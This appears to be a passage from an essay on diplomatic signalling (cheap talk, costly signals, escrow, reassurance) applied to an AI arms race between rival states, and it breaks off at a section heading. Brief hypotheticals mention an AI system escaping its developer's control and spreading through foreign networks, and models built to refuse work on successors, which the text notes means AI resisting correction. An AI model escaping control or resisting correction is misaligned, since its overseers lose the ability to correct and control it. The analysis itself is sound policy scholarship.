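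Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that talk had often helped in games where both players would like to cooperate, but had little or no lasting effect where interests conflicted, as in bargaining. In an AI race, state A doesn't know which kind of game it is in, because its rival, B, may be a state that would race or arm whatever A did.

### How talk can stop an arms race

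In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons without seeing the other's choice. Each knows the strength of its own financial, political or moral reasons not to arm, but not the strength of the other's. Nearly all countries would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few have such weak reasons not to arm that they arm regardless. A very small chance of facing one of these few can be enough to ruin cooperation.

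Some invented numbers show how the trouble spreads. Say that a country loses 10 if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.08 if it arms alone. The cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A country that thinks its rival will arm with probability p should arm if its own cost is below

0.08 × (1 − p) + 10p

Countries whose cost of arming is below 0.08 arm whatever happens, and they make up 1% of the total. Knowing this, every country puts p, the probability that its rival arms, at 1% or more, so those with costs below about 0.18 arm too. This raises the share that arms to 2.2%, which raises the cost limit to 0.30. The share then rises to 3.8%, 5.7% and 8% in the next steps, reaches 40% by the tenth, and includes every country by the fourteenth. An arms race is therefore certain even though each country may be 99% sure that its rival isn't committed to arming.

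The chain would break if low-cost countries were rare enough. With the same 1% of committed countries but nobody else's cost below 1, no one would join at the second step. Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition: the chain runs all the way if, for every cost c, the share of countries with costs of c or less is at least c divided by the loss from being caught unarmed.

They then let the countries talk first. The obvious arrangement, in which peaceful countries call themselves doves and aggressive ones call themselves hawks, does not work, because an aggressive country gains by claiming to be a dove. The arrangement that does work is odder. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

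| Type | Share | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 1.12) | 14% | "dove" | Arms |
| Fairly tough (1.12 to 1.58) | 6% | "hawk" | Arms unless the rival also said "hawk" |
| Normal (above 1.58) | 80% | "dove" | Arms only if the rival said "hawk" |

Very tough countries say "dove" because they want an unarmed victim. Normal countries say it because they want to avoid an arms race. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what the other side does, and they say "hawk" because it lets them know for sure what the other side will do. Neither side arms if the rival also says "hawk", and both arm if the rival says "dove".

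The chain breaks because the fairly tough countries, which would have spread fear from the very tough to the normal, have identified themselves and are no longer in the group that says "dove". A normal country that hears "dove" knows there is a 15% chance that the speaker is very tough. At that risk it should arm only if its cost of arming is below about 1.55, and every normal country's cost is higher.

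Without talk, both countries always arm. With talk, the chances in this example are 65% that neither arms, 22% that a very tough country arms against a normal one, and 13% that both arm. Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as committed countries become rarer. Under the same equations, the chance that neither side arms is 86% if one country in a thousand is committed, and 95% if one in ten thousand is. If more than about 8% are committed, this arrangement cannot work.

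In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the message "dove" is almost useless as evidence, since hearing it only moves a country's estimate of the chance that its rival is very tough from 14% to 15%. Talk still keeps the peace, even though it doesn't show that either country is peaceful. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but did not intend to respect the treaty. The British knew they could not easily assess his strength and thought that trusting him was a chance worth taking. Normal countries in the model take the same gamble, and for some of them the trust turns out to be misplaced.

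The result assumes that the gain from arming alone is small, that each country's costs are independent of the other's, and that both countries can speak and arm. It also assumes that each country behaves as a single decision-maker, though Baliga and Sjöström later studied extremists who provoke conflict from outside. They warn that the result does not apply to starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage. The result could apply to A and B's decisions about how fast to build AI, but probably not to a decision by A to hit B's missiles.

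### A reputation for honesty

The countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model meet only once, but real governments deal with each other for decades. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that this gives them a reason to tell the truth, because a state caught bluffing loses some of its ability to persuade others later. A state that wants to be believed on important issues should therefore admit when an issue is not worth a fight.

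Put simply, let g be what a state gains from a bluff, q the chance that others find it out, V the value of being believed in later disputes, and s the chance that those disputes will still matter to it. Honesty pays when

q × s × V > g

Suppose a bluff would gain B 3, others would expose it half the time, and being believed later is worth 10. B should then be honest as long as s is above 0.6. Concern for reputation keeps B honest only if the reputation is worth more than the bluff, so it works better in everyday disputes than in one that decides the race.

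Sartori tested her theory on militarised disputes between 1816 and 1993. Tingley and Walter summarise her results as showing that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only when the sender had already built its credibility by using force. If so, diplomacy worked because of a reputation that the sender had made sacrifices to build. Some scholars doubt that reputations of this kind matter much. Trager thinks they do, but that they cannot explain some of the clearest cases of private diplomacy.

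### Threats that make the other side prepare

In one of those cases, in 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Because the answer was private, Bismarck, the German chancellor, faced no audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public threat or promise. The wording was also too vague to put much of Germany's reputation at risk. The Russians believed it anyway, and from then on they expected Germany to support Austria.

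Trager argues that Germany was taking a risk by speaking up. If Russia thought Germany was hostile, it might ally with France, Germany's main enemy, which would hurt Germany whether or not it ever fought for Austria. Germany would have kept quiet if it didn't care much about Austria, so Russia could infer that Germany did care.

In his model, a sender either threatens its target or does not. The target can give in, stand firm, or stand firm and prepare for war, and once prepared it may attack. In his worked example, the sender has a 50% chance of winning a war against an unprepared target and a 30% chance against a prepared one. Before any message, the target thinks there is a 14% chance that the sender would fight over the issue. The sender thinks there is a 34% chance that the target would respond to a threat by preparing and going to war.

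That danger deters some, but not all, of the senders that would not fight, and the sender threatens 46% of the time. After a threat, the target's estimate that the sender would fight rises from 14% to 31%, and after silence it drops to zero. The target gives in to 66% of threats and never gives in without one. In this example, a sender that would fight is a little under three times as likely to make a private threat as one that would not. A threat is therefore useful evidence, though more than two-thirds of threats are bluffs.

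The strength of the evidence depends on how dangerous it is to make a threat. Trager varied the target's expected willingness to fight, and his results can be set out as follows:

| Chance that the target would prepare and fight | Chance that the sender would fight, after a threat | The same, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 13% |
| 34% | 31% | 0% |
| 31% | 26% | 0% |

Threats are rarer and more convincing when the target is likely to fight back. But in the top row, silence is barely reassuring, because the most determined senders have begun to keep quiet. They expect that a warning would only make the target prepare, so they prefer to attack by surprise. If the target becomes even more dangerous, no determined sender gives a warning, and talk conveys no information. Talk is also uninformative when the target seems very likely to give in, because everyone threatens.

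Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor is Trager's example of a determined state keeping quiet. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences instead of stopping construction. In some of the model's wars, the target would have given in to a warning, but the sender doesn't know this and so gives none. Overall, though, talk makes war less likely. In the last row of the table, the probability of war is 4%, compared with 14% without communication.

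### Evidence from the archives and the laboratory

In *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, Trager (2017) went on to study how officials formed their views of other states. He used the Confidential Print, a collection of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. He recorded the inferences in these documents about the security intentions of the other European great powers between 1855 and July 1914. A second dataset covers the demands, offers and assurances those powers made from 1900 until the First World War.

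Sartori describes the main results in a review of Trager's book, in Maddux, Hall and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-16* (2020). British officials drew a much larger share of their inferences from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons-building or the balance of power. As one of Trager's models predicts, they also learned more from the threats of weaker adversaries, which risk more by threatening.

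This is good evidence that officials listened to private diplomacy, but weaker evidence that they were right to. Sartori notes that diplomats write partly to persuade and impress their superiors, and that a foreign ministry is more likely than a military staff to write about what it hears through diplomacy. A similar study of Admiralty papers might have found more inferences from ships. Todd Hall, another reviewer, notes that these diplomats were experienced and all understood the rules of diplomacy. Marcus Holmes, a third, adds that most of the book's cases concern what a state would do within days, weeks or months. But A wants to know what B would do if A neared superintelligence, which may be years away.

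Tingley and Walter used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of words more cleanly. A defender faced eight challengers one after another, and each chose whether to enter the defender's territory. Entering was better than staying out only if the defender backed down. One defender in three was "strong" and preferred to fight, while the rest were "weak" and preferred to give in. Challengers did not know the defender's type, but they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challengers. Participants played this game five times without messages, and then defenders could privately tell each challenger whether they would fight. Later challengers did not see the message, so a defender lost nothing by bluffing.

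When there were no messages, 83% of first challengers entered, but only 38% did after a threat. Standard theory predicts that the messages should have no effect, because every defender wants to look strong. The effect faded after the second challenger, as players began to judge defenders by their record, but it persisted even for defenders who had already backed down. Challengers entered against them 95% of the time without messages and 85% after a threat.

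Threatening to fight the first challenger also made weak defenders more likely to do so. Those who had already backed down once gained nothing by keeping their word, but they fought 17% of the time when they could send threats and less than 3% of the time when they could not.

Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown challengers that the defender understood the game. They also suggest that some people dislike lying or want to be consistent. The second idea fits the results better, because defenders almost always threatened when they could, and one can't learn much about a sender from a message that nearly everyone sends. Making the threat may have led some defenders to fight who had not intended to. If leaders behave the same way, a leader who bluffs may later decide to fight.

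The experiment's players were undergraduates, and only 16 defenders were included in the comparison of how the same person behaved with and without messages. The rounds with messages always came last, so practice may explain some of the fall in entry. Still, the experiment suggests that threats have most influence when rivals have no record of past behavior to judge by, which is roughly the position of two governments facing superintelligence for the first time.

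### Which conditions survive in an AI race

A reputation for honesty is probably the first safeguard to fail. In the example above, B should be honest as long as the chance that later disputes will matter to it is above 0.6. Suppose that chance would normally be 0.9. If B thinks the probability that the race will end with one side holding a decisive strategic advantage is above a third, B does better by bluffing. This is true almost regardless of which side B expects to win, because a winner that can impose its will doesn't need others to believe it, and a loser may have nothing left to bargain over.

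Patell and Guest see the same difficulty in American promises of restraint. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, so a bad reputation is less of a threat to a state that may soon be too powerful for others to punish. An aggressive state could promise restraint and break its word once it had the advantage. But Patell and Guest also think that a rival might expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would only have to hold until the rival caught up. How much reputation matters depends on what the leaders believe, because those who doubt that anyone can win outright have ordinary reasons to protect theirs.

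Whether talk could stop an arms race in the way Baliga and Sjöström describe depends on the same doubt. Their result requires the gain from arming alone to be small, but a decisive advantage would be an enormous gain. With the invented figures used above, the arrangement would fail if A saw even a 10% chance that B would race whatever A did. Other figures would give a different limit. The leaders most open to this kind of talk would be those who see little to gain from racing alone, because they fear losing control of their own AI or expect the other side to copy it within months.

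Trager's mechanism works better here, because the sender faces consequences long before anyone wins the race. If B threatened A's data centres in private, A could build air defences, disperse its chips, find new allies or strike first, each of which would soon hurt B. Such a threat, with a likelihood ratio of just under three, would raise A's estimate from 5% to about 13%. But A's report came from an ally, which doesn't run the risks that would make B's own words informative.

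A learns very little from B's denial, because a reluctant B would deny the plan truthfully and a determined B would deny it in order to find the data centres undefended. A could learn more from what B says on subjects where B's bias is small because the two want nearly the same thing. If B warned that one of its AI systems had escaped its control and was spreading through foreign networks, A would have good reason to listen, since B would gain little by making it up and would need A's help.

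## Signals that are believed because they cost something

B can try to make its words more convincing by taking on a burden. Moving troops, building shelters and making a public vow all burden B more than a denial would, or may do so later. But however heavy the burden, A can learn B's type only if one type would accept it and the other would not. In an AI race, the dishonest type may be more willing to accept it.

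### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover whatever happens next, for instance on mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that will harm them only if they break it. The usual example is a public threat, which exposes the leader to audience costs. Voters may punish a president who promises to defend an island and then doesn't defend it.

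Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two differences allow four combinations, of which scholars had studied only two:

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Sunk cost: mobilising troops | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters |
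| Pays later | Installment cost: running a base abroad | Tied hands: making a public threat |

Suppose the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it would defend the ally. The construction is a sunk cost, and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year. The construction money is already spent, but an adversary has to judge whether Washington will keep paying for the upkeep.

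A reducible cost is one the sender bears up front but partly recovers if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters are a waste of money in peacetime, but they save lives in a war, so a government that has built them has less to lose by fighting. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and this report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Both measures could reduce American losses in a war, but neither improved America's chance of winning.

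A could look for signs of this kind. If B meant to bomb A's data centres, it would expect A to retaliate against B's data centres, so it might disperse its chips or move people away from likely targets. A would learn more from this than from B's denial, but it still couldn't be sure, because B would take the same precautions if it feared A but was reluctant to attack.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Mobilisation is the textbook example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that it also ties hands, because troops already in place make victory more likely and so make fighting more attractive. When a model includes both effects, some bluffing still occurs.

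### What separates an honest sender from a bluffer

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how large a sunk cost has to be. With the paper's figures multiplied by 100, a defender holds a territory worth 300 to it if it is resolved and 80 if it is not. Either type would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war costs it 150. The resolved defender expects 0.6 × 300 − 150 = 30 from a war, so it fights if attacked. The unresolved defender expects 0.6 × 80 − 150 = −102, so it gives way. If challengers believe that the defender is resolved, 40% of them stay away and the rest still attack.

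Looking resolved is therefore worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the unresolved defender, which would otherwise lose the territory. It is worth 0.4 × (300 − 30) = 108 to the resolved one, which would otherwise have to fight for it. A sunk cost between 32 and 108 separates the types. At 20, the unresolved defender would pay as well, and challengers would have no reason to believe the signal. More generally, if being believed is worth H to the honest type and D to the dishonest type, a sunk cost of m separates them when

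D < m < H

No such m exists unless the honest type has more to gain from being believed.

An honest defender loses less by making a public vow. A resolved defender will fight if attacked, so it never incurs the penalty for backing down. An unresolved defender that made the same vow would have to back down in the 60% of cases where the challenger attacks anyway. A penalty of a little over 53 makes that a losing bet (0.6 × 53 ≈ 32), so the unresolved defender doesn't make the vow and neither type incurs the penalty. This is why Fearon found that tying hands leaves the sender better off on average than sinking costs.

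Tying hands can also cause wars. If the penalty for backing down is above 102, even an unresolved defender would rather fight. If a convincing vow kept two-thirds of challengers away instead of 40%, the unresolved defender would gain on average by making one. It would keep the territory when challengers stayed away, but the other third of the time it would fight a war it did not want.

### Reassuring a rival

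The signals discussed so far convey resolve, and the danger is that a weak state pretends to be strong. When a state tries to reassure a rival, the danger is instead that it is hiding aggressive aims. Yoder points out that a resolved state can vow to fight without giving anything up, whereas a peaceful state that disarms becomes more vulnerable to every other country too. Andrew Kydd once suggested that leaders could tie their hands by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology, but Yoder objects that this would also hamper them against hostile third parties.

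As a state grows stronger, its threats become more credible and its promises less so. If it threatens to fight now, it will be even more willing to fight later. But its good behaviour now may only reflect the constraints it faces, as Yoder argues. A rising state's motives are also harder to read. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain could not easily tell whether a protectionist United States opposed the open trading order or was merely leaving Britain to maintain it.

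Kydd nevertheless argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that trustworthy states can reassure each other. By trustworthy, he means that a state would rather cooperate than exploit a partner that cooperates. Such a state can begin with a concession that exposes it a little. The concession has to be small enough that the state would survive being exploited, but large enough that at least some untrustworthy states would be unwilling to make it. If the other side responds in kind, both can risk more next time.

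Suppose, with invented numbers, that B can withdraw its forces from A's border a tenth at a time. A trustworthy B loses 2 in security with each tenth. An untrustworthy B loses 6, because it also gives up positions it hoped to attack from. A's trust is worth 20 to a trustworthy B and 30 to an untrustworthy one. A withdrawal of two-tenths should not reassure A much, because an untrustworthy B would accept a loss of 12 to gain 30. A withdrawal of six-tenths is stronger evidence, because an untrustworthy B would lose 36, more than A's trust is worth to it, while a trustworthy B would lose only 12. B can withdraw the six-tenths in stages. If a trustworthy B starts with two-tenths and A exploits the gap, it will have lost only 4 and can stop there.

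Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, announced in 1988 that the Soviet army would shrink by 500,000 men, and then let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist Soviet Union would have found it harder and harder to take these steps. Rosato found that the superpowers were acutely uncertain about each other throughout these years. Both accounts can be true, because Western leaders could have become much more trusting and still have been unsure.

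Step-by-step reassurance works only if concessions hurt an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one, relative to what each gains from being trusted. Gorbachev's concessions met this condition because an expansionist state would have wanted to keep Eastern Europe. The equivalent concession in an AI race is less obvious.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives AI examples of each of the four kinds of cost. A government or company could tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or sink costs in large testing facilities. It could take on installment costs by accounting for the chips in its data centres year after year. Investing in models that people can interpret would be a reducible cost, because the investment may pay off later.

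Most of these examples are better evidence of care than of peaceful aims. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would also want well-tested models that its own engineers understand, so B would learn little about A's intentions from A's testing facilities. Chip accounting is more promising because it would hinder a secret military project, but it is only as reliable as the checks behind it. CSET also points out that private firms lead the technology and may not think about costs as governments do. For example, a foreign ministry might look for a diplomatic message in safety tests that a company published to please customers.

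### When the prize is a decisive strategic advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy other countries' independence. They adapt Fearon's model into a three-stage game between A, the leader in AI, and its rival B. First, A, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses a signal. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack preventively. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit B.

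Let a war cost each side 20, and count a peaceful outcome as zero, so that avoiding war is worth 20 to both types of A. Exploiting B is worth a further 80 to the aggressive type and nothing to the restrained one. Assume that B will hold back if A pays a certain sunk cost and attack if it doesn't. A's payoffs are then:

| Sunk cost | Restrained A, if it pays | Aggressive A, if it pays | Either type, if it does not pay |
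|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −15 | 65 | −20 |
| 50 | −50 | 30 | −20 |
| 110 | −110 | −30 | −20 |

Being believed is worth 20 to the honest type of A and 100 to the aggressive type, which is lying about its intentions, so no sunk cost can identify the honest type. If the signal costs 15, both types pay and B learns nothing. If it costs 50, only the aggressive type would pay, so a very large sacrifice would, if anything, be a bad sign. If it costs 110, neither pays. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because A pays them whether or not it exploits B.

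A penalty that A incurs only if it exploits B doesn't help B tell which type A is, because both types would accept it. The restrained type can accept any penalty because it will never incur it, and the aggressive type accepts because refusing means war. Acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of A's type. A large enough penalty can still protect B by changing the aggressive type's incentives. If the penalty is 50, the aggressive type waits for its advantage, exploits B anyway and keeps 30. If the penalty is above 80, exploiting B would leave the aggressive type worse off, so B is safe from both types.

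Patell and Guest find one exception, in which accepting or refusing a penalty does reveal A's type. An aggressive A may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, B will catch up and become dangerous. Suppose this worry makes leaving B alone worth −30 to A, which is worse than fighting now. Any penalty above 100 then makes the aggressive type refuse and go to war, while the restrained type accepts. B learns A's type, but if A is aggressive, B learns this only by fighting it. The worry also makes an aggressive A harder to restrain. A penalty of 90 would have stopped it without the worry, but with the worry it does better by exploiting B and taking the penalty (−10) than by leaving B alone (−30).

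The 80 in this example is a guess about a future in which A is far more powerful. A cost that matters to A today might not matter then, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If advanced AI makes A's economy many times larger, a sum that is large today would be trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country came out ahead, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think some cost to A's reputation would remain, because most leaders would rather be admired than rule as tyrants, but they doubt it would be large enough to stop A from breaking its promise.

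The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that A's leaders or their aims may change before the advantage arrives. Suppose B would lose 20 by attacking and 100 if A exploited it. B does better by holding back only if the chance of exploitation is at most 20%. It could therefore trust A's current president completely and still attack because it saw a 25% chance that a successor would exploit it. Officials have no experience of such power, so a rival may well assume that it would corrupt them. Penalties do not solve this problem either. A penalty of 90 would deter a government that valued exploitation at 80, but not a later one that valued it at 120.

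### Deposits and built-in limits

A penalty above 80 could take the form of escrow, one of Patell and Guest's proposals, in which A hands valuable assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. In Quek's scheme this is a reducible cost, because A gets its deposit back, or keeps the use of it, if it honors its commitment.

Patell and Guest see three problems with escrow. First, if the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive A would wait until then to attack. They therefore suggest that A keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if A attacked anyone. Second, a deposit large enough to restrain A after an AI boom may be politically unthinkable before one. They suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Third,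 an A strong enough to crush B might be strong enough to take its deposit back, although it would have to strike B and the host at the same time. The scheme also needs a host willing to punish the most powerful country in the world.

Patell and Guest's other main proposal is to build the limits into the AI systems. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. If A's systems reliably refused to help subjugate another country, A would have given up the option of using them that way instead of just attaching a penalty to it.

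Nobody can yet build such a system. Users still get models to do things that their developers forbid, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. B would also have to check that A had no secret models without the limits, and an absence is hard to prove. Harmless research might produce weapons as a by-product, and a limited model might help to build an unlimited successor. Patell and Guest consider making each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same limits, but that means deliberately building AI systems that resist correction, which many safety researchers regard as dangerous in itself. It could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

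Some proposals involve weapons. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which is simpler than it sounds because the missile only has to detect its own location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack is much harder to build, since both sides would try to feed it false evidence about whether an attack had happened. A country might also agree to a mechanism that would cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

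In the near term, A could take more modest steps, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike. A 2014 bill required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only hours, so a similar rule might not cover it. Special rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were on the way.

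Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, and they doubt that the United States would agree today to the most drastic ones. They are more hopeful if B is unsure that A will gain a decisive advantage. In the example above, B attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 20%. If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, A has to convince B that the chance of abuse is below 20%. But if B sees a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that A is on course for it if it is possible, A only has to bring B's estimate of the chance of abuse down to 40%, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 is just under 20%. Imperfect measures might be enough to do this.

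This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on how bad B thinks the loss would be. A government that expected to lose its country might think exploitation would be fifty times worse than a war. If B's leaders thought so, they would attack at any chance of exploitation above 2%. With the same doubts about A's advantage, A would then have to bring the chance of abuse down to about 4%.

### Choosing the signal in advance

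Signals might also cost less if a state settled in advance what they would mean. In the earlier example, the resolved defender had to spend at least 32, because the unresolved one would have copied anything cheaper. Sawada and colleagues ask what happens if the defender adopts a binding rule before it learns how much it will value the territory. The rule might require a military exercise if the defender turns out to be resolved, and no exercise if it doesn't. An unresolved defender then cannot copy the signal, so the exercise only has to be noticeable. In their example, the cheapest noticeable action costs 10.

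Since the two types only have to act differently, the rule can also assign the cost to whichever type is less likely. The expected cost of each arrangement is as follows:

| Arrangement | 20% chance of being resolved | 80% chance of being resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No rule; resolved type spends 32 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| Rule: resolved type spends 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rule: unresolved type spends 10 | 8 | 2 |

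If the defender will probably be willing to fight, the cheapest signaling rule reverses the usual meaning of a costly act. Under this rule, the challenger takes an exercise as a sign that the defender will not fight, and silence as a sign that it will.

The rule does not lock anyone into a war, because the defender can still choose later whether to fight or give way. Sawada and colleagues find that large audience costs still serve the defender better, if a leader can create them. When audience costs are too small to stop bluffing, the committed signal is better for the defender and leads to fewer wars, because challengers have no bluffs to call. A somewhat larger audience cost can even hurt the defender if it still fails to deter bluffing, because bluffers who back down incur it.

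Sawada and colleagues suggest making the rule binding through laws or automated systems, and cite the American system of alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues that Moscow would read any lowering of the alert as a sign.

The idea is weak because nobody can measure resolve. If a law requires a military exercise whenever a territory is vital, officials have to decide whether it is vital, and a government that lacks resolve has as much reason to misapply the law as to lie to the challenger. Sawada and colleagues leave this kind of imperfect commitment for later work. The idea looks more practical where the rule depends on something that outsiders can observe or courts can enforce.

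Sawada and colleagues write about deterrence, but a rule chosen in advance might also help with the type shift problem, because A's present leaders do not know what their successors will want. The present leaders could pass a law requiring any government to publish a notice before removing the limits on its military AI. B would then be reassured until a notice warned it of a change, though it would still have to judge whether a government bent on domination would obey the law. Patell and Guest similarly propose public procedures for changing a model's specification.

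### What observers believe

These models describe how rational observers should respond to costly signals. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines how officials did respond, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. The study used statistical learning to track, week by week, what the Soviet Union and East Germany said in public and in private, and how resolved the White House thought the Soviets were.

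Katagiri and Min found that material acts influenced the White House more than statements did, and that private statements had more effect than public ones, although theories of audience costs predict that public statements should have more. They attribute this to noise in the public statements. American monitors recorded over 10,700 Soviet public items about Berlin, written for many audiences, whereas a private letter could address one reader on one subject. The finding fits Trager's evidence that British officials took private diplomacy seriously.

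The study covers one crisis and one government's interpretation of it. Soviet leaders did not face elections, so their public threats may have carried unusually small audience costs, which makes Berlin a weak test of the theory. Material acts also change the military situation, so the White House would have had to consider them even if they were no evidence of Soviet intentions.

Costly signals can also be misunderstood. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Soviet leaders were baffled, and many of them concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

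Quek tested the four kinds of cost separately, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of 10. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw only one version. The average ratings were:

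| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made a threat more believable only when the state making the threat could recover them by fighting. For the other three kinds of cost (sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs), a threat with a small cost was no more believable than one with no cost, which supports Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal can look like a lack of resolve. High costs made threats more believable for sunk costs and tied hands, but the evidence that they did so for installment costs was weak.

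The wording mattered a lot, as the first column shows. A cost of 0 is the same for every kind of cost, but the ratings for threats with a cost of 0 range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for every kind except reducible costs. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows. All four experiments were about threats, so they aren't direct evidence about reassurance.

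In earlier experiments, published in 2016, Quek had people play a signalling game for money. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signals carried information. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A signal can therefore distinguish more resolved senders from less resolved ones and still fail because the receiver does not draw the inference.

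Researchers have studied audience costs far more than the other kinds. In the standard experiment, which Michael Tomz introduced in 2007, some people read that a president stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read that the president threatened to intervene but didn't. People disapprove more of the president who made the threat. It is much less clear that their disapproval is large enough to make leaders carry out their threats. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Sawada and colleagues' survey of the field cites a 2026 review by Hiroyuki Hoshiro and a 2026 meta-analysis of case evidence by Shiping Tang. Sawada and colleagues judge that there is evidence for audience costs, but thinner evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader.

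The evidence is weaker still for promises of restraint. According to Yoder, experiments have found that broken assurances carry smaller audience costs than broken threats, or none. Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But people in a survey are judging a leader who broke a promise in an ordinary dispute, and they might be more forgiving if breaking it had made their own country supreme.

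## Threats to strike first as a bargaining tool

A government may threaten to attack because it intends to, or because the threat might win concessions without a fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why even rational governments have reason to seem more willing to fight than they are, and why this can cause wars that nobody wanted.

### The gain from a false claim

Fearon asked why wars happen, since both sides lose something by fighting and would almost always have preferred some settlement beforehand. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. Either can start a war, which each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Both then expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from war. Neither will accept a settlement worth less than 30, but any split that gives A between 30 and 70 is better for both than war.

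One of Fearon's explanations for why the two states may fight anyway is that each knows its own costs and can gain by lying about them. Suppose this time that A bluffs, saying that a war would cost it only 5, perhaps because its people are unusually willing to bear losses. A state with that cost would expect 45 from a war, so the least A appears willing to accept rises from 30 to 45. If B believes the claim and hands over 45, A gains 15 from the bluff.

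B can concede 45 and keep 55, or it can call the bluff by offering only 30. If A was lying, A takes the 30 and B keeps 70. If A was telling the truth, A fights, and B can expect only 30. Let q be the probability that the claim is true. B should call the bluff when

70(1 − q) + 30q > 55, which means q < 37.5%

If B makes the low offer, war follows whenever A's claim is true. When B puts q at 30%, the low offer is still its best choice, and three times in ten it leads to a war in which the two sides lose a combined 25. Both would do better than war with any split that gave A between 45 and 70. An honest A can't get such a split by explaining itself, because a lying A would give the same explanation.

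Fearon proved that in his basic model, statements that carry no penalty for bluffing leave the risk of war the same as if nobody had spoken. Trager later found exceptions where speaking up is itself dangerous, but Fearon's result describes a good deal of history. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the Russian warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

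### When the threat is to strike first

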